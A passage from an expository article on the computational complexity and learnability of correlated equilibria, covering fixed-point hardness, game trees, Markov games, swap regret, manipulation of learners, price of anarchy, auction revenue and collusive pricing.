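How small $\alpha$ must be depends on how quickly the chain moves between points, which isn't known in advance, so the proof follows the chain for increasingly long times, one per scale. The entropy of the chain's position (the uncertainty about where it is) never falls and is at most $\ln k$ when there are $k$ points. With $r$ scales, the entropy therefore rises by at most $(\ln k)/r$ at some scale. At that scale, the longer time adds almost no new points to those the chain could already reach in small steps, so the points are close together. The number of scales only has to grow like $\log k$, which keeps the construction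 small.

Anagnostides and colleagues had already proved hardness for fixed sets of constant size in low dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the several-scales argument that extended the result to high dimensions.

### What accuracy makes the problem hard

Finding a fixed set with error $d^{-c}$ is PPAD-hard for every polynomial limit $d^C$ on the number of points, where $c$ depends on $C$. The hardness result needs some limit on the number of points, because applying $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times produces a fixed set with error $\varepsilon$ and about $1/\varepsilon$ points.

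The results for correlated equilibria inherit this limit. They concern equilibria whose support, the set of strategy combinations that the mediator might recommend, has at most a prescribed polynomial size. In a polytope game, each strategy set is a polytope given by a list of inequalities, and each utility is linear in each player's own strategy. If $L$ is the length of the game's description, computing a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard at the following accuracies:

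| Game | Accuracy ε |
|---|---|
| Two players on a cube with quadratic concave utilities | $d^{-c}$ |
| Polytope games | $2^{-\text{poly}(L)}$ |
| Polytope games, if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true | $L^{-c}$ |

The polytope results need only a constant number of players. Their proof has to remove the squares from the utilities. Expanding $-\lVert x-y\rVert^2$ gives $2\langle x,y\rangle-\lVert x\rVert^2-\lVert y\rVert^2$. The first term is linear in each of $x$ and $y$, and player 1 can't influence the last, so only the squares of player 1's own coordinates cause difficulty. For each coordinate $x_i$, player 1 also chooses a number $t_i$, which is subtracted from player 1's utility. Linear constraints keep $t_i$ above an approximation to $x_i^2$, and player 1 makes $t_i$ as small as they allow.

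The approximation uses the map $T(x) = \min\{2x, 2-2x\}$, which folds the interval in half. The function $x - T(x)/4$ agrees with $x^2$ at 0, 1/2 and 1, but at 1/4 it equals 1/8 instead of 1/16. Subtracting $T(T(x))/16$ corrects this value. Each further fold doubles the number of straight pieces, divides the largest error by four, and adds only a few inequalities. An exponentially small error therefore requires only polynomially many constraints. Additional players copy $x$ and supply the factors needed to evaluate $f$.

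The map $f$ comes from a generalised circuit, a network of simple arithmetic and comparison gates that may contain loops. If a solution must satisfy every gate, no coordinate of the fixed point may be far off, so the average error must shrink as the circuit grows. The proof then needs polynomially many scales, the smallest of them exponentially small. If the problem stays hard when a constant fraction of the gates may fail, a constant average error is enough. The number of scales then grows only logarithmically, and the proof gives hardness even at inverse-polynomial accuracy.

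As *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) explains, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that satisfying all but a small constant fraction of the gates is still PPAD-hard, which is known as the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has announced a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues present the result that relies on the conjecture as conditional until human experts have verified the proof. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) also treats the conjecture as an assumption, which it uses to show that another equilibrium problem is hard at constant error.

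Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so finding a correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. In polytope games with these limits on support and accuracy, the two problems are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove unconditionally that, for quadratic concave games, any algorithm that learns about the game only by querying the players' payoffs at chosen points needs $2^{\Omega(d/\log d)}$ queries, even if it is randomised.

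A mediator can use a program to draw recommendations from the support instead of listing it. The hardness of fixed sets extends to such programs under randomised reductions, even when the support is exponentially large, but the required accuracy then becomes exponentially small.

### Game trees

The strategy sets of game trees are polytopes of a special kind, and they leave no obvious room for the folding constraints. Hardness for polytope games therefore does not settle the complexity of NFCE. In November 2026, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved that finding an exact NFCE is no harder than the problems in PPAD, for any number of players with perfect recall. Their method has four steps:

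1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium with an exponentially small error, which is a problem in PPAD.
2. Write each player's strategy as a mixture of at most $d_i + 1$ plans, where $d_i$ is the dimension of the player's strategy set.
3. Combine the players' plans one player at a time. After each player, solve a linear program that discards most combinations but leaves the average gain from every deviation unchanged.
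4. Solve a final linear program for an exact NFCE on the remaining combinations.

At most $1 + \sum_i d_i(d_i+1)$ combinations remain. If two players each have 52 two-way decisions, each player has $2^{52}$ plans, but the method finds an NFCE that mixes at most 5,513 combinations. The smallest achievable gap on a given list of combinations is either zero or above a threshold that depends on the game. The error in the first step is below this threshold, so the smallest gap must be zero and the final program has a solution.

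Cheval and colleagues also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the support may contain at most $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ combinations. It remains PPAD-complete if this limit is raised to the larger of $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ and $\lfloor |V|^2/36 \rfloor$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the tree.

The proof starts from a matrix game with $r$ actions per player, in which finding a Nash equilibrium with error $1/r$ is PPAD-hard. A fair coin decides whether the players play this game or a matching game with $m$ labels. In the matching game, player 1 wins if the labels agree and player 2 wins if they differ. If a player could infer from their whole plan that one of the opponent's labels was more likely than another, they could exploit it. So all of the opponent's labels must be equally likely given that plan, and this alone takes at least $m^2$ combinations.

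The limit on the support is only slightly larger than $m^2$, so the players' actions in the original game must be nearly independent. With $r = 10$, the construction uses $m = 8192$ labels, and the limit exceeds $m^2$ by 0.2%. The actions are then close enough to independent that the players' separate action frequencies form a Nash equilibrium with an error of at most 0.034, below the required 0.1.

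With a looser limit, an NFCE would be easy to find in these particular games. Linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium of the original $10 \times 10$ game that mixes at most 181 combinations. If the mediator draws the labels independently and uniformly, the result is an NFCE with at most $181m^2$ combinations. The proof therefore gives little information about algorithms that may return larger supports. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether finding an NFCE is PPAD-hard without a limit or with a looser one, but in polytope games the problem is hard for every polynomial limit.

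Finding a good NFCE is much harder than finding any NFCE. Cheval and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has an NFCE with total payoff above a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For several weaker notions, the same question is only NP-complete. In 2026, Florian Horn strengthened the NFCE result to EXPTIME-hardness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption. A short list of combinations is easy to check, so unless NP equals EXPTIME, some games have good equilibria but none with a short description.

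### Markov games with few players

In a Markov game, all players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. These actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A plan covers every state, so the number of plans is exponential. Even so, in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues find an approximate NFCE efficiently if the number of players is fixed and the game has a finite number of stages.

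Ordinary backward induction fails in the stop-or-enter game because the recommendation for the second stage reveals whether entering is worthwhile. The new algorithm avoids this by using a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, in which a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same after every recommendation. The coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky lacks this property because player 1 gets 2 after one recommendation and 1 after the other. If each player got 1 with either composer, the coin toss would have the property but still would not be a Nash equilibrium.

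To find such an equilibrium in a matrix game, the algorithm tries combinations of constant payoffs, one for each player, from a fine grid. Once these payoffs are fixed, all the conditions are linear in the joint distribution, so a linear program can check each combination. Some combination succeeds because a Nash equilibrium always has constant expectations. With a grid of width 0.01, this takes about 10,000 linear programs for two players and $10^{10}$ for five.

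The algorithm works backwards from the last stage. At each state, it includes the values already computed for later states in the payoffs and finds a constant-expectation CE. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently, so a player who reads the whole plan in advance learns almost nothing about how much any later state is worth and has no reason to avoid any of them. With $S$ states, $H$ stages, $n$ players and at most $A$ actions per player, the running time is $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, times a polynomial in the number of digits in the input.

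If recommendations must be independent across states, the algorithm's limits are hard to overcome, because finding an NFCE is PPAD-hard with many players when ε is of order $1/n$, and with three players when ε is exponentially small. Both hardness results hold even for games with two stages. The algorithm does not extend to general game trees, because players with hidden information cannot solve the rest of the game separately at each point. Even for two-player game trees, nobody knows whether an approximate NFCE can be found in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

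### Deviation sets and game classes

The table combines the classification by Anagnostides and colleagues in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* with the result of Cheval and colleagues. "Compute" requires time polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with a constant number of players. "Learn" requires low regret against an adversary after a number of rounds polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The $k$-dimensional deviations are those built from polynomially many features. The "PPAD-hard" entries refer to equilibria with a prescribed polynomial support and the accuracies given above. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed, TreeSwap makes learning polynomial for the last row too.

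| Deviations | Task | Game trees | Polytope games | Quadratic concave games | General concave games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Compute | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear | Learn | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| $k$-dimensional | Compute | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | As hard as fixed points of contractions |
| $k$-dimensional | Learn | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
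| All | Compute | In PPAD; PPAD-complete for two players under certain support limits, otherwise open | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| All | Learn | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

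## Deciding which level of rationality is enough

Linear deviations are computationally tractable in all of these classes of games, while full correlated equilibrium often is not. Whether a richer Φ is worth the extra computation depends on what the equilibrium has to guarantee. Someone designing a mediator wants players to obey, someone deploying a learning algorithm may fear a clever opponent, and a regulator cares about prices, so they need different sets of deviations.

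### Obedience and commitment

If players see their recommendations and are free to ignore them, only a CE gives all of them a reason to obey. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave another argument for CE, which needs neither a mediator nor repeated play. In Aumann's model, a state of the world $\omega$ specifies everything relevant, including each player's action. The players share a common prior probability distribution over the states, and each has some private information about the actual state. Player $i$'s action $s_i(\omega)$ can depend only on that player's information. If, in every state, each player's action maximises their expected utility given their information, the resulting distribution of actions is a CE.

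The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Proposition 3.11* sets out, takes a few lines. Let $\phi$ be any map on player $i$'s actions. The player knows $s_i$ and could have played $\phi(s_i)$ instead, so rationality implies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \mid \text{information of } i\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\phi(s_i), s_{-i}) \mid \text{information of } i\big] .$$

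Averaging over all states with the common prior removes the conditioning and leaves the CE inequality for $\phi$. In this model, a player's mixed strategy represents the others' uncertainty about what that player will do, so nobody has to randomise.

The case for correlated equilibrium depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann attributes all differences in people's probabilities to differences in their information, which may include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Without it, rational players can play something other than a correlated equilibrium. Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Each expects the other to show heads with probability 0.9, so player 1 shows heads, player 2 shows tails, and both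 are 90% sure of winning. Both maximise expected utility, but this outcome is not a correlated equilibrium, because player 1 would gain by switching to tails.

*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) assumes only that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The result is a weaker concept, equivalent to a form of correlated equilibrium in which players may disagree about the probabilities. A common prior is a much more plausible assumption when a mediator actually announces $\mu$ and the players believe the announcement.

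The case for CCE is that commitment can make every player better off, as it does in Moulin and Vial's game. But something has to hold the players to their commitment. For this reason, *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) considers CCE harder to justify in some applications.

Commitment is realistic when players hand over control before the mediator draws a recommendation. An advertiser, for instance, might authorise a program to place whatever bids the mediator chooses. A contract can also commit players by fining disobedience. In Moulin and Vial's game, nobody can gain more than 2 by disobeying a recommendation, so a fine of 2 is enough. But if the advertiser can watch the program and override it, or if nobody can detect disobedience, the mediator needs a CE. In a game tree, the right notion depends on what the players see before they act.

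### Dominated actions

A small change to the four-action game used earlier to test a distribution shows how little CCE can demand. Raise the zeros in the row player's last two rows to 0.1, and change the column player's payoffs in the same way. The row player's payoffs are now

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
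| **4** | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In an exact CCE, both players can use strictly dominated actions in every round. In this game, action 3 strictly dominates action 1, and action 4 strictly dominates action 2. A mediator who recommends 1 to both players or 2 to both, each with probability 1/2, still produces an exact CCE. Obeying earns 2, while always playing 3 or always playing 4 earns $(3 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55$.

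No CE recommends a strictly dominated action. If $b$ beats $a$ by at least $\delta > 0$ against every combination of the others' actions, replacing $a$ by $b$ gains at least $\delta$ whenever player $i$ hears $a$. So the gain table entry $g_i(a,b)$ is at least $\delta\,\mu_i(a)$, where $\mu_i(a)$ is the probability of hearing $a$. In a CE this entry is at most zero, so $\mu_i(a) = 0$. If the swap gap is ε, the total probability of such actions is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$, because a player can replace them all at once and gain at least $\delta$ each time. Here $\delta = 0.1$, so with a swap gap of 0.01, dominated actions can still be played in up to 10% of the rounds.

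Excluding dominated actions can make the players worse off. Once actions 1 and 2 are gone, every remaining combination gives each player 0.1, so every CE of this game does too, whereas the CCE gives each player 2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the players do well only if something prevents them from following their individual incentives.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, also construct a CCE that consists entirely of strictly dominated actions. They start from a game in which two players want to coordinate on A or B, and add an inferior copy of each action that lowers its user's payoff by up to 1/2. Coordinating on each inferior copy half the time is a CCE because a player who commits to the original A or B coordinates only half the time.

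They also prove that many learners with no external regret still abandon dominated actions. Whenever some actions have positive regret, meaning that playing one of them in every round would have earned more than the learner did, these learners play only those actions. Suppose the largest regret per round is ε. The best fixed action would then have earned at most ε more per round than the learner did, so the learner plays only actions within ε of the best reply to the opponent's average play. Once ε is below $\delta$, this rules out any action that another one always beats by $\delta$. Multiplicative weights drops dominated actions too, since each round multiplies the weight of such an action, relative to the better one, by at most $e^{-\eta\delta}$.

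Other algorithms do not. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct learners whose play converges to a CCE at the fast rate of $1/T$ even though every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round. The learners' choices follow a cycle. In the modified four-action game, two players who alternate between (1, 1) and (2, 2) would have the same property.

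Someone who knows the payoffs and only wants to exclude dominated actions needs fewer deviations than CE requires. The constant maps are enough if we add, for each dominated action, a map that replaces it with a better one. In the four-action game, this adds two maps per player. But choosing just any notion between CCE and CE may not exclude dominated actions. Piliouras and colleagues prove that proximal correlated equilibrium, which ordinary gradient descent approaches, can still give them positive probability.

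### An opponent who exploits the learner

A strategic opponent who knows a learner's algorithm can choose moves to influence the learner's later play. The usual benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to one mixed strategy when the learner plays a best response and breaks ties in the opponent's favor. The tutorial chapter *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability* calls a learner manipulable if the opponent can earn strictly more than this value by varying its play over time, an idea it credits to Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan.

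In 2019 these three researchers showed that an opponent can manipulate multiplicative weights and similar algorithms with no external regret. The following game is of the kind they used, with the opponent's payoff first in each cell:

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent: Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent: Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

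The opponent wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. If the opponent commits to playing Up with probability $p$, Middle earns the learner $1 - 2p$ and Right earns 0, so the learner chooses Right only if $p$ is at least 1/2. The opponent's payoff is then $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0. Inducing Left also gives the opponent 0, and inducing Middle gives −2, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Now let the opponent play Up for the first half of the rounds and Down for the second half. Multiplicative weights mostly plays the action with the highest total utility so far:

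| Share of rounds | Opponent plays | Learner mostly plays | Opponent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | Up | Left | 0 |
| Next 5% | Down | Left | 0 |
| Last 45% | Down | Right | 2 |

By half-time, Left's total payoff is $0.05T$, Right's is 0 and Middle's is $-0.5T$. The opponent then plays Down, which soon wipes out Left's lead, but Middle takes the whole second half to catch up with Right. Over all $T$ rounds, the opponent earns about 0.9 per round. The learner earns about 0, as much as the best fixed action, so it has almost no external regret. But it would have earned $0.45T$ more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

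Against a learner with no swap regret, the opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value on average. Let $y_b$ be the opponent's average mixed strategy over the rounds in which the learner plays $b$. Because the learner has no swap regret, $b$ is a best response to $y_b$. In those rounds the opponent therefore earns no more than it could by committing to $y_b$, which is at most the Stackelberg value. Averaging over all $b$ gives the same bound for the whole history. If swap regret is not zero but grows more slowly than $T$, any advantage the opponent has over the Stackelberg value per round shrinks to zero.

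Conversely, an algorithm without low swap regret is manipulable in some game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to construct such a game from any sequence of utilities on which the algorithm has swap regret $R$. The opponent has one action for each round of the sequence, so it may need a great many actions. By playing them in order, it earns at least $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value over the whole game.

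In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli measure how much the choice of Φ affects payoffs by giving each player a different Φ. To find the most that an opponent can earn against a learner with no external regret, they maximise the opponent's payoff over all joint distributions from which the learner has no profitable constant deviation, placing no constraint on the opponent. This is a linear program, and in the game above its value is about 1.05 per round. Some learner with no external regret does concede that much, although particular algorithms may concede less. Replacing the learner's constant deviations with internal ones lowers the value to 0, the Stackelberg value.

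Protection against manipulation limits what the opponent gains but does not maximise the learner's own payoff. Brown and colleagues find that in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, if two players both use algorithms with no swap regret, at least one would do significantly better by choosing at the outset to play its Stackelberg strategy. In some games, against an opponent with no swap regret, having no external regret is never worse than having no swap regret and is sometimes better. *Hierarchies Of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) likewise finds that in many two-player games, algorithms with no swap regret earn less and let their opponents earn more. It attributes this to a difference in how fast the algorithms effectively learn.

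The Stackelberg benchmark, too, is meant for games with one learner. An opponent can guarantee this value against a single no-regret learner, but *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the opponent earns strictly less. The paper therefore redefines the benchmark to allow for correlation between the learners. Conversely, low swap regret does not prevent an opponent from manipulating learners jointly, as shown by the earlier example of two learners who try to match a third player.

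### Profile swap regret

In a matrix game, resisting manipulation requires low swap regret. In games with larger strategy sets, minimizing full swap regret takes too much computation, and the strategic value of minimizing linear swap regret was unclear. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the exact condition for resisting manipulation in two-player polytope games and called it low profile swap regret.

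If both players' utilities are linear in each player's strategy, their average payoffs depend on the history only through

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x^t \otimes y^t ,$$

the table of average products $x^t_i y^t_j$ of the learner's and the opponent's coordinates. Many histories have the same table. For each list of strategy pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ with weights $\lambda_k$ that reproduces $\kappa$, we can work out how much the learner would gain by responding optimally to every $y_k$:

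$$\sum_k \lambda_k \Big[\max_{x} u_L(x, y_k) - u_L(x_k, y_k)\Big] .$$

Profile swap regret per round is the smallest value of this sum over all such lists.

The earlier player says "heads" with probability 0.6 when the coin shows heads and 0.4 when it shows tails. Each correct combination of guess and coin has an average frequency of 0.3, and each wrong one has 0.2. The same frequencies arise if the player says "heads" half the time, against a coin that shows heads with probability 0.6, and "tails" the other half, against a coin that shows heads with probability 0.4. Every guess is then a best response, so the profile swap regret is zero. Full swap regret was 0.4 per round because it depends on the order of the rounds, which doesn't affect either player's average payoff.

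Let $S$ be the set of tables that arise entirely from best responses. If $\kappa$ is in $S$, the opponent's average payoff is an average of payoffs against best responses, none of which exceeds the Stackelberg value. If $\kappa$ is outside $S$, a hyperplane separates it from $S$, and we can use the hyperplane's coefficients as the opponent's payoffs. An opponent with these payoffs earns more from $\kappa$ than from any strategy to which the learner best-responds, so it beats its Stackelberg value by manipulating the learner.

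Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard. A learner can still keep it to order $\sqrt{T}$ in polynomial time, which limits any opponent's total gain from manipulation to order $\sqrt{dT}$. The simpler response-based method of Anagnostides and colleagues also keeps profile swap regret low. The characterisation assumes that the learner observes the opponent's strategies. A learner who sees only its own utilities must satisfy a stricter condition, low polytope swap regret, which is measured using the most favourable decomposition of its strategy into pure strategies in each round.

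In matrix games, correlated equilibria are both the outcomes a mediator can implement and the outcomes non-manipulable learners reach. In polytope games, the two sets differ. A mediator whose advice has to satisfy both players at once can implement only normal-form correlated equilibria. Players with low profile swap regret can also reach outcomes for which each player could imagine a suitable mediator, but no single mediator would satisfy both. The hardness results for full correlated equilibrium therefore apply to building a mediator, but not to building a learner that only needs to resist manipulation.

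### Total cost and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Tim Roughgarden's smoothness condition gives an upper bound on it. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s cost, let $C$ be the sum of all players' costs, and let $a^*$ be the combination with the lowest total. A game is smooth with parameters $\lambda$ and $\nu < 1$ if, for every combination $a$,

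$$\sum_i c_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\,C(a^*) + \nu\,C(a) .$$

If $\mu$ is a CCE, no player can lower their average cost by committing to $a_i^*$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[C(a)] \le \sum_i \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[c_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})\big] \le \lambda\,C(a^*) + \nu\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[C(a)] ,$$

and therefore $\mathbb{E}_\mu[C(a)] \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\nu}\,C(a^*)$. With $n$ players and a deviation gap of ε, the bound rises by at most $n\varepsilon/(1-\nu)$.

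The proof uses only one constant deviation per player, so adding deviations to Φ gives inequalities that the proof does not use. In congestion games where the cost of each resource is $\alpha x + \beta$ for $x$ users, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ non-negative, the parameters are 5/3 and 1/3, so the bound is 5/2.

No choice of Φ can improve this figure, because some pure Nash equilibria attain it. In a standard example, three drivers are arranged in a circle, each with a main road and a side road. The cost of using a road is the number of drivers on it. Each driver can take their own two roads, or make a detour over the other two drivers' main roads and the next driver's side road. If everyone uses their own roads, each driver's cost is 2. If everyone makes the detour, each driver's cost is $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$. A driver who alone switched back would still have a cost of $3 + 2 = 5$, so the detour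 outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and hence a Φ-equilibrium for every Φ.

Piliouras and colleagues object that such worst cases are unstable. If either of the other drivers uses their own roads with any positive probability, the detour becomes strictly worse for the remaining driver. Natural learning dynamics therefore move away from this equilibrium, so the bound, though correct, can be far worse than the outcomes learners reach.

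The ratio also depends on how one measures costs. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's cost is 0.0001 if they use different roads and 0.01 if they share one. If both choose at random, which is a Nash equilibrium, the average cost is 50.5 times the minimum. The 5/2 bound doesn't apply because $\beta$ is negative here. Adding the same large constant to every cost would bring the ratio close to 1 without changing anyone's incentives. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded if $\beta$ can be negative, even when all actual costs are positive.

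### Revenue in first-price auctions

An auctioneer has more reason to care about Φ than someone interested only in smoothness bounds. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Let two bidders value an item at 1, with a coin toss to break ties. A mediator draws one bid and recommends it to both, and the probability that this bid is at most $b$ is

$$F(b) = \frac{1}{e(1-b)} \quad \text{for } 0 \le b \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} .$$

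A bidder who commits to a fixed positive bid $b$ in this range wins with probability $F(b)$ and earns $(1-b)F(b) = 1/e$ on average. Obeying also earns $1/e$, about 0.37, so this is a CCE. The auctioneer receives only $1 - 2/e$, or about 0.26. It is far from a CE, because a bidder who hears $b$ knows the other bidder heard $b$ too, so bidding slightly more would win every time instead of half the time.

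In every CE, by contrast, revenue is close to the second-highest valuation $v_2$. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, extend this to approximate equilibria when bids are multiples of $1/k$. They prove that in an ε-approximate CE the average revenue is at least

$$v_2 - \frac{3}{k} - \Theta(\varepsilon k^2) .$$

The proof treats the lowest possible revenue as the value of a linear program and bounds it from below by constructing a solution to the dual program. Earlier arguments gave an error that grew faster than any polynomial in $k$.

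If all bidders have the optimal swap regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$, revenue is within order $1/k + \varepsilon$ of $v_2$ after order $k^5/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is $10^{14}$ rounds, ignoring constants, which would take about 3,000 years at one auction per millisecond. In experiments by Ipsen and Skoulakis, revenue converged faster than the bound suggests. Still, an auctioneer shouldn't count on the CE guarantee just because the bidders' swap regret will eventually become small.

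### Collusive prices

Reading $1-b$ as a price turns the auction example into one of collusion. Two sellers with no costs offer the same product to a buyer who will pay up to 1 and chooses the cheaper offer. If both always post the same price, drawn from the corresponding distribution, the average price is $2/e$, or about 0.74, while the competitive price is zero. Each seller earns 0.37 on average, and no fixed price would have earned either of them more, so neither has any external regret.

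Ordinary learning algorithms might never find this arrangement, but algorithms with a formal guarantee of no external regret can sustain it. Brown and colleagues prove that for every CCE of a two-player game, there are two such algorithms that converge to it when played against each other. Both follow a common schedule. If one departs from it too many times, the other switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm, so its guarantee holds against any opponent. On a finite grid of prices, two sellers could use this construction to keep prices high.

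A test for swap regret would detect the two sellers. Whenever either one posts a price, a slightly lower price would nearly double that seller's sales, so both have large swap regret even though their external regret is zero. This is why the pricing audits described earlier use a form of swap regret.

Low swap regret still allows sellers to benefit from coordination. In a market with the payoffs of chicken, they could take turns, as drivers do at a traffic light. Anagnostides and colleagues report that Jason Hartline, Chang Wang and Chenhao Zhang introduced a stricter notion in 2026, information-value-free correlated equilibrium. Judging by the name, the information in a recommendation should have no value to the player. If so, a Nash equilibrium qualifies, but the traffic light does not, since a driver who saw no signal could earn at most 0 instead of 1/2. These equilibria are easy to compute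 for someone who knows the game, but a broad class of learning algorithms cannot learn them, so a regulator who wanted this standard could not rely on sellers' algorithms to reach it on their own.

### Chaotic play with low regret

Piliouras and colleagues mainly criticize the whole practice of judging learners by their regret. They construct six-player, two-action games in which replicator dynamics are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point lead to completely different paths. Yet every player's swap regret per round falls like $1/T$, and the average joint play approaches a CE. Each player's average strategy even converges to a Nash equilibrium, although the joint distribution does not.

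These games come from a known chaotic system with three players, with an exact copy of each player added and the two groups coupled. The chaos requires each player and their copy to start with identical strategies, which has probability zero if the starting point is random. In simulations with slight differences between players and their copies, play left the chaotic region but entered one of several cycles rather than settling down, and which cycle it entered depended on the exact disturbance.

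Enlarging Φ would not help, since these players already have low regret for every map on their actions. The result is a strong argument against using convergence to CE to predict what players will do next, but the guarantees about averages still hold. A player who looks back on the chaotic history finds no profitable swap, and if the game is smooth, the bound on average cost applies. A mediator who draws recommendations from the average distribution can also expect players to obey them, even if the learning that produced it was erratic.

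Another of their examples concerns traffic with a very large number of drivers, where the cost of a road is a polynomial of degree $p$ in its traffic. With ordinary step sizes, gradient descent can overshoot so badly that the average cost is $2^p$ times the optimum, or 1,024 times when $p = 10$. The classical bound on this ratio for equilibria grows only like $p/\ln p$. The classical convergence results avoid overshooting by making the steps very small relative to the highest possible cost. The overshooting learners do not reach low regret, so their high costs do not contradict the equilibrium bound. But the example shows that a designer has to verify low regret at realistic learning rates.

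Predicting play itself requires results about particular algorithms. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk provide some for two-player games. In potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching, their learners' average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria. In Lloyd Shapley's three-action game, the averages either approach the only Nash equilibrium or keep moving along a hexagon around it. The learners have no external regret in either case.
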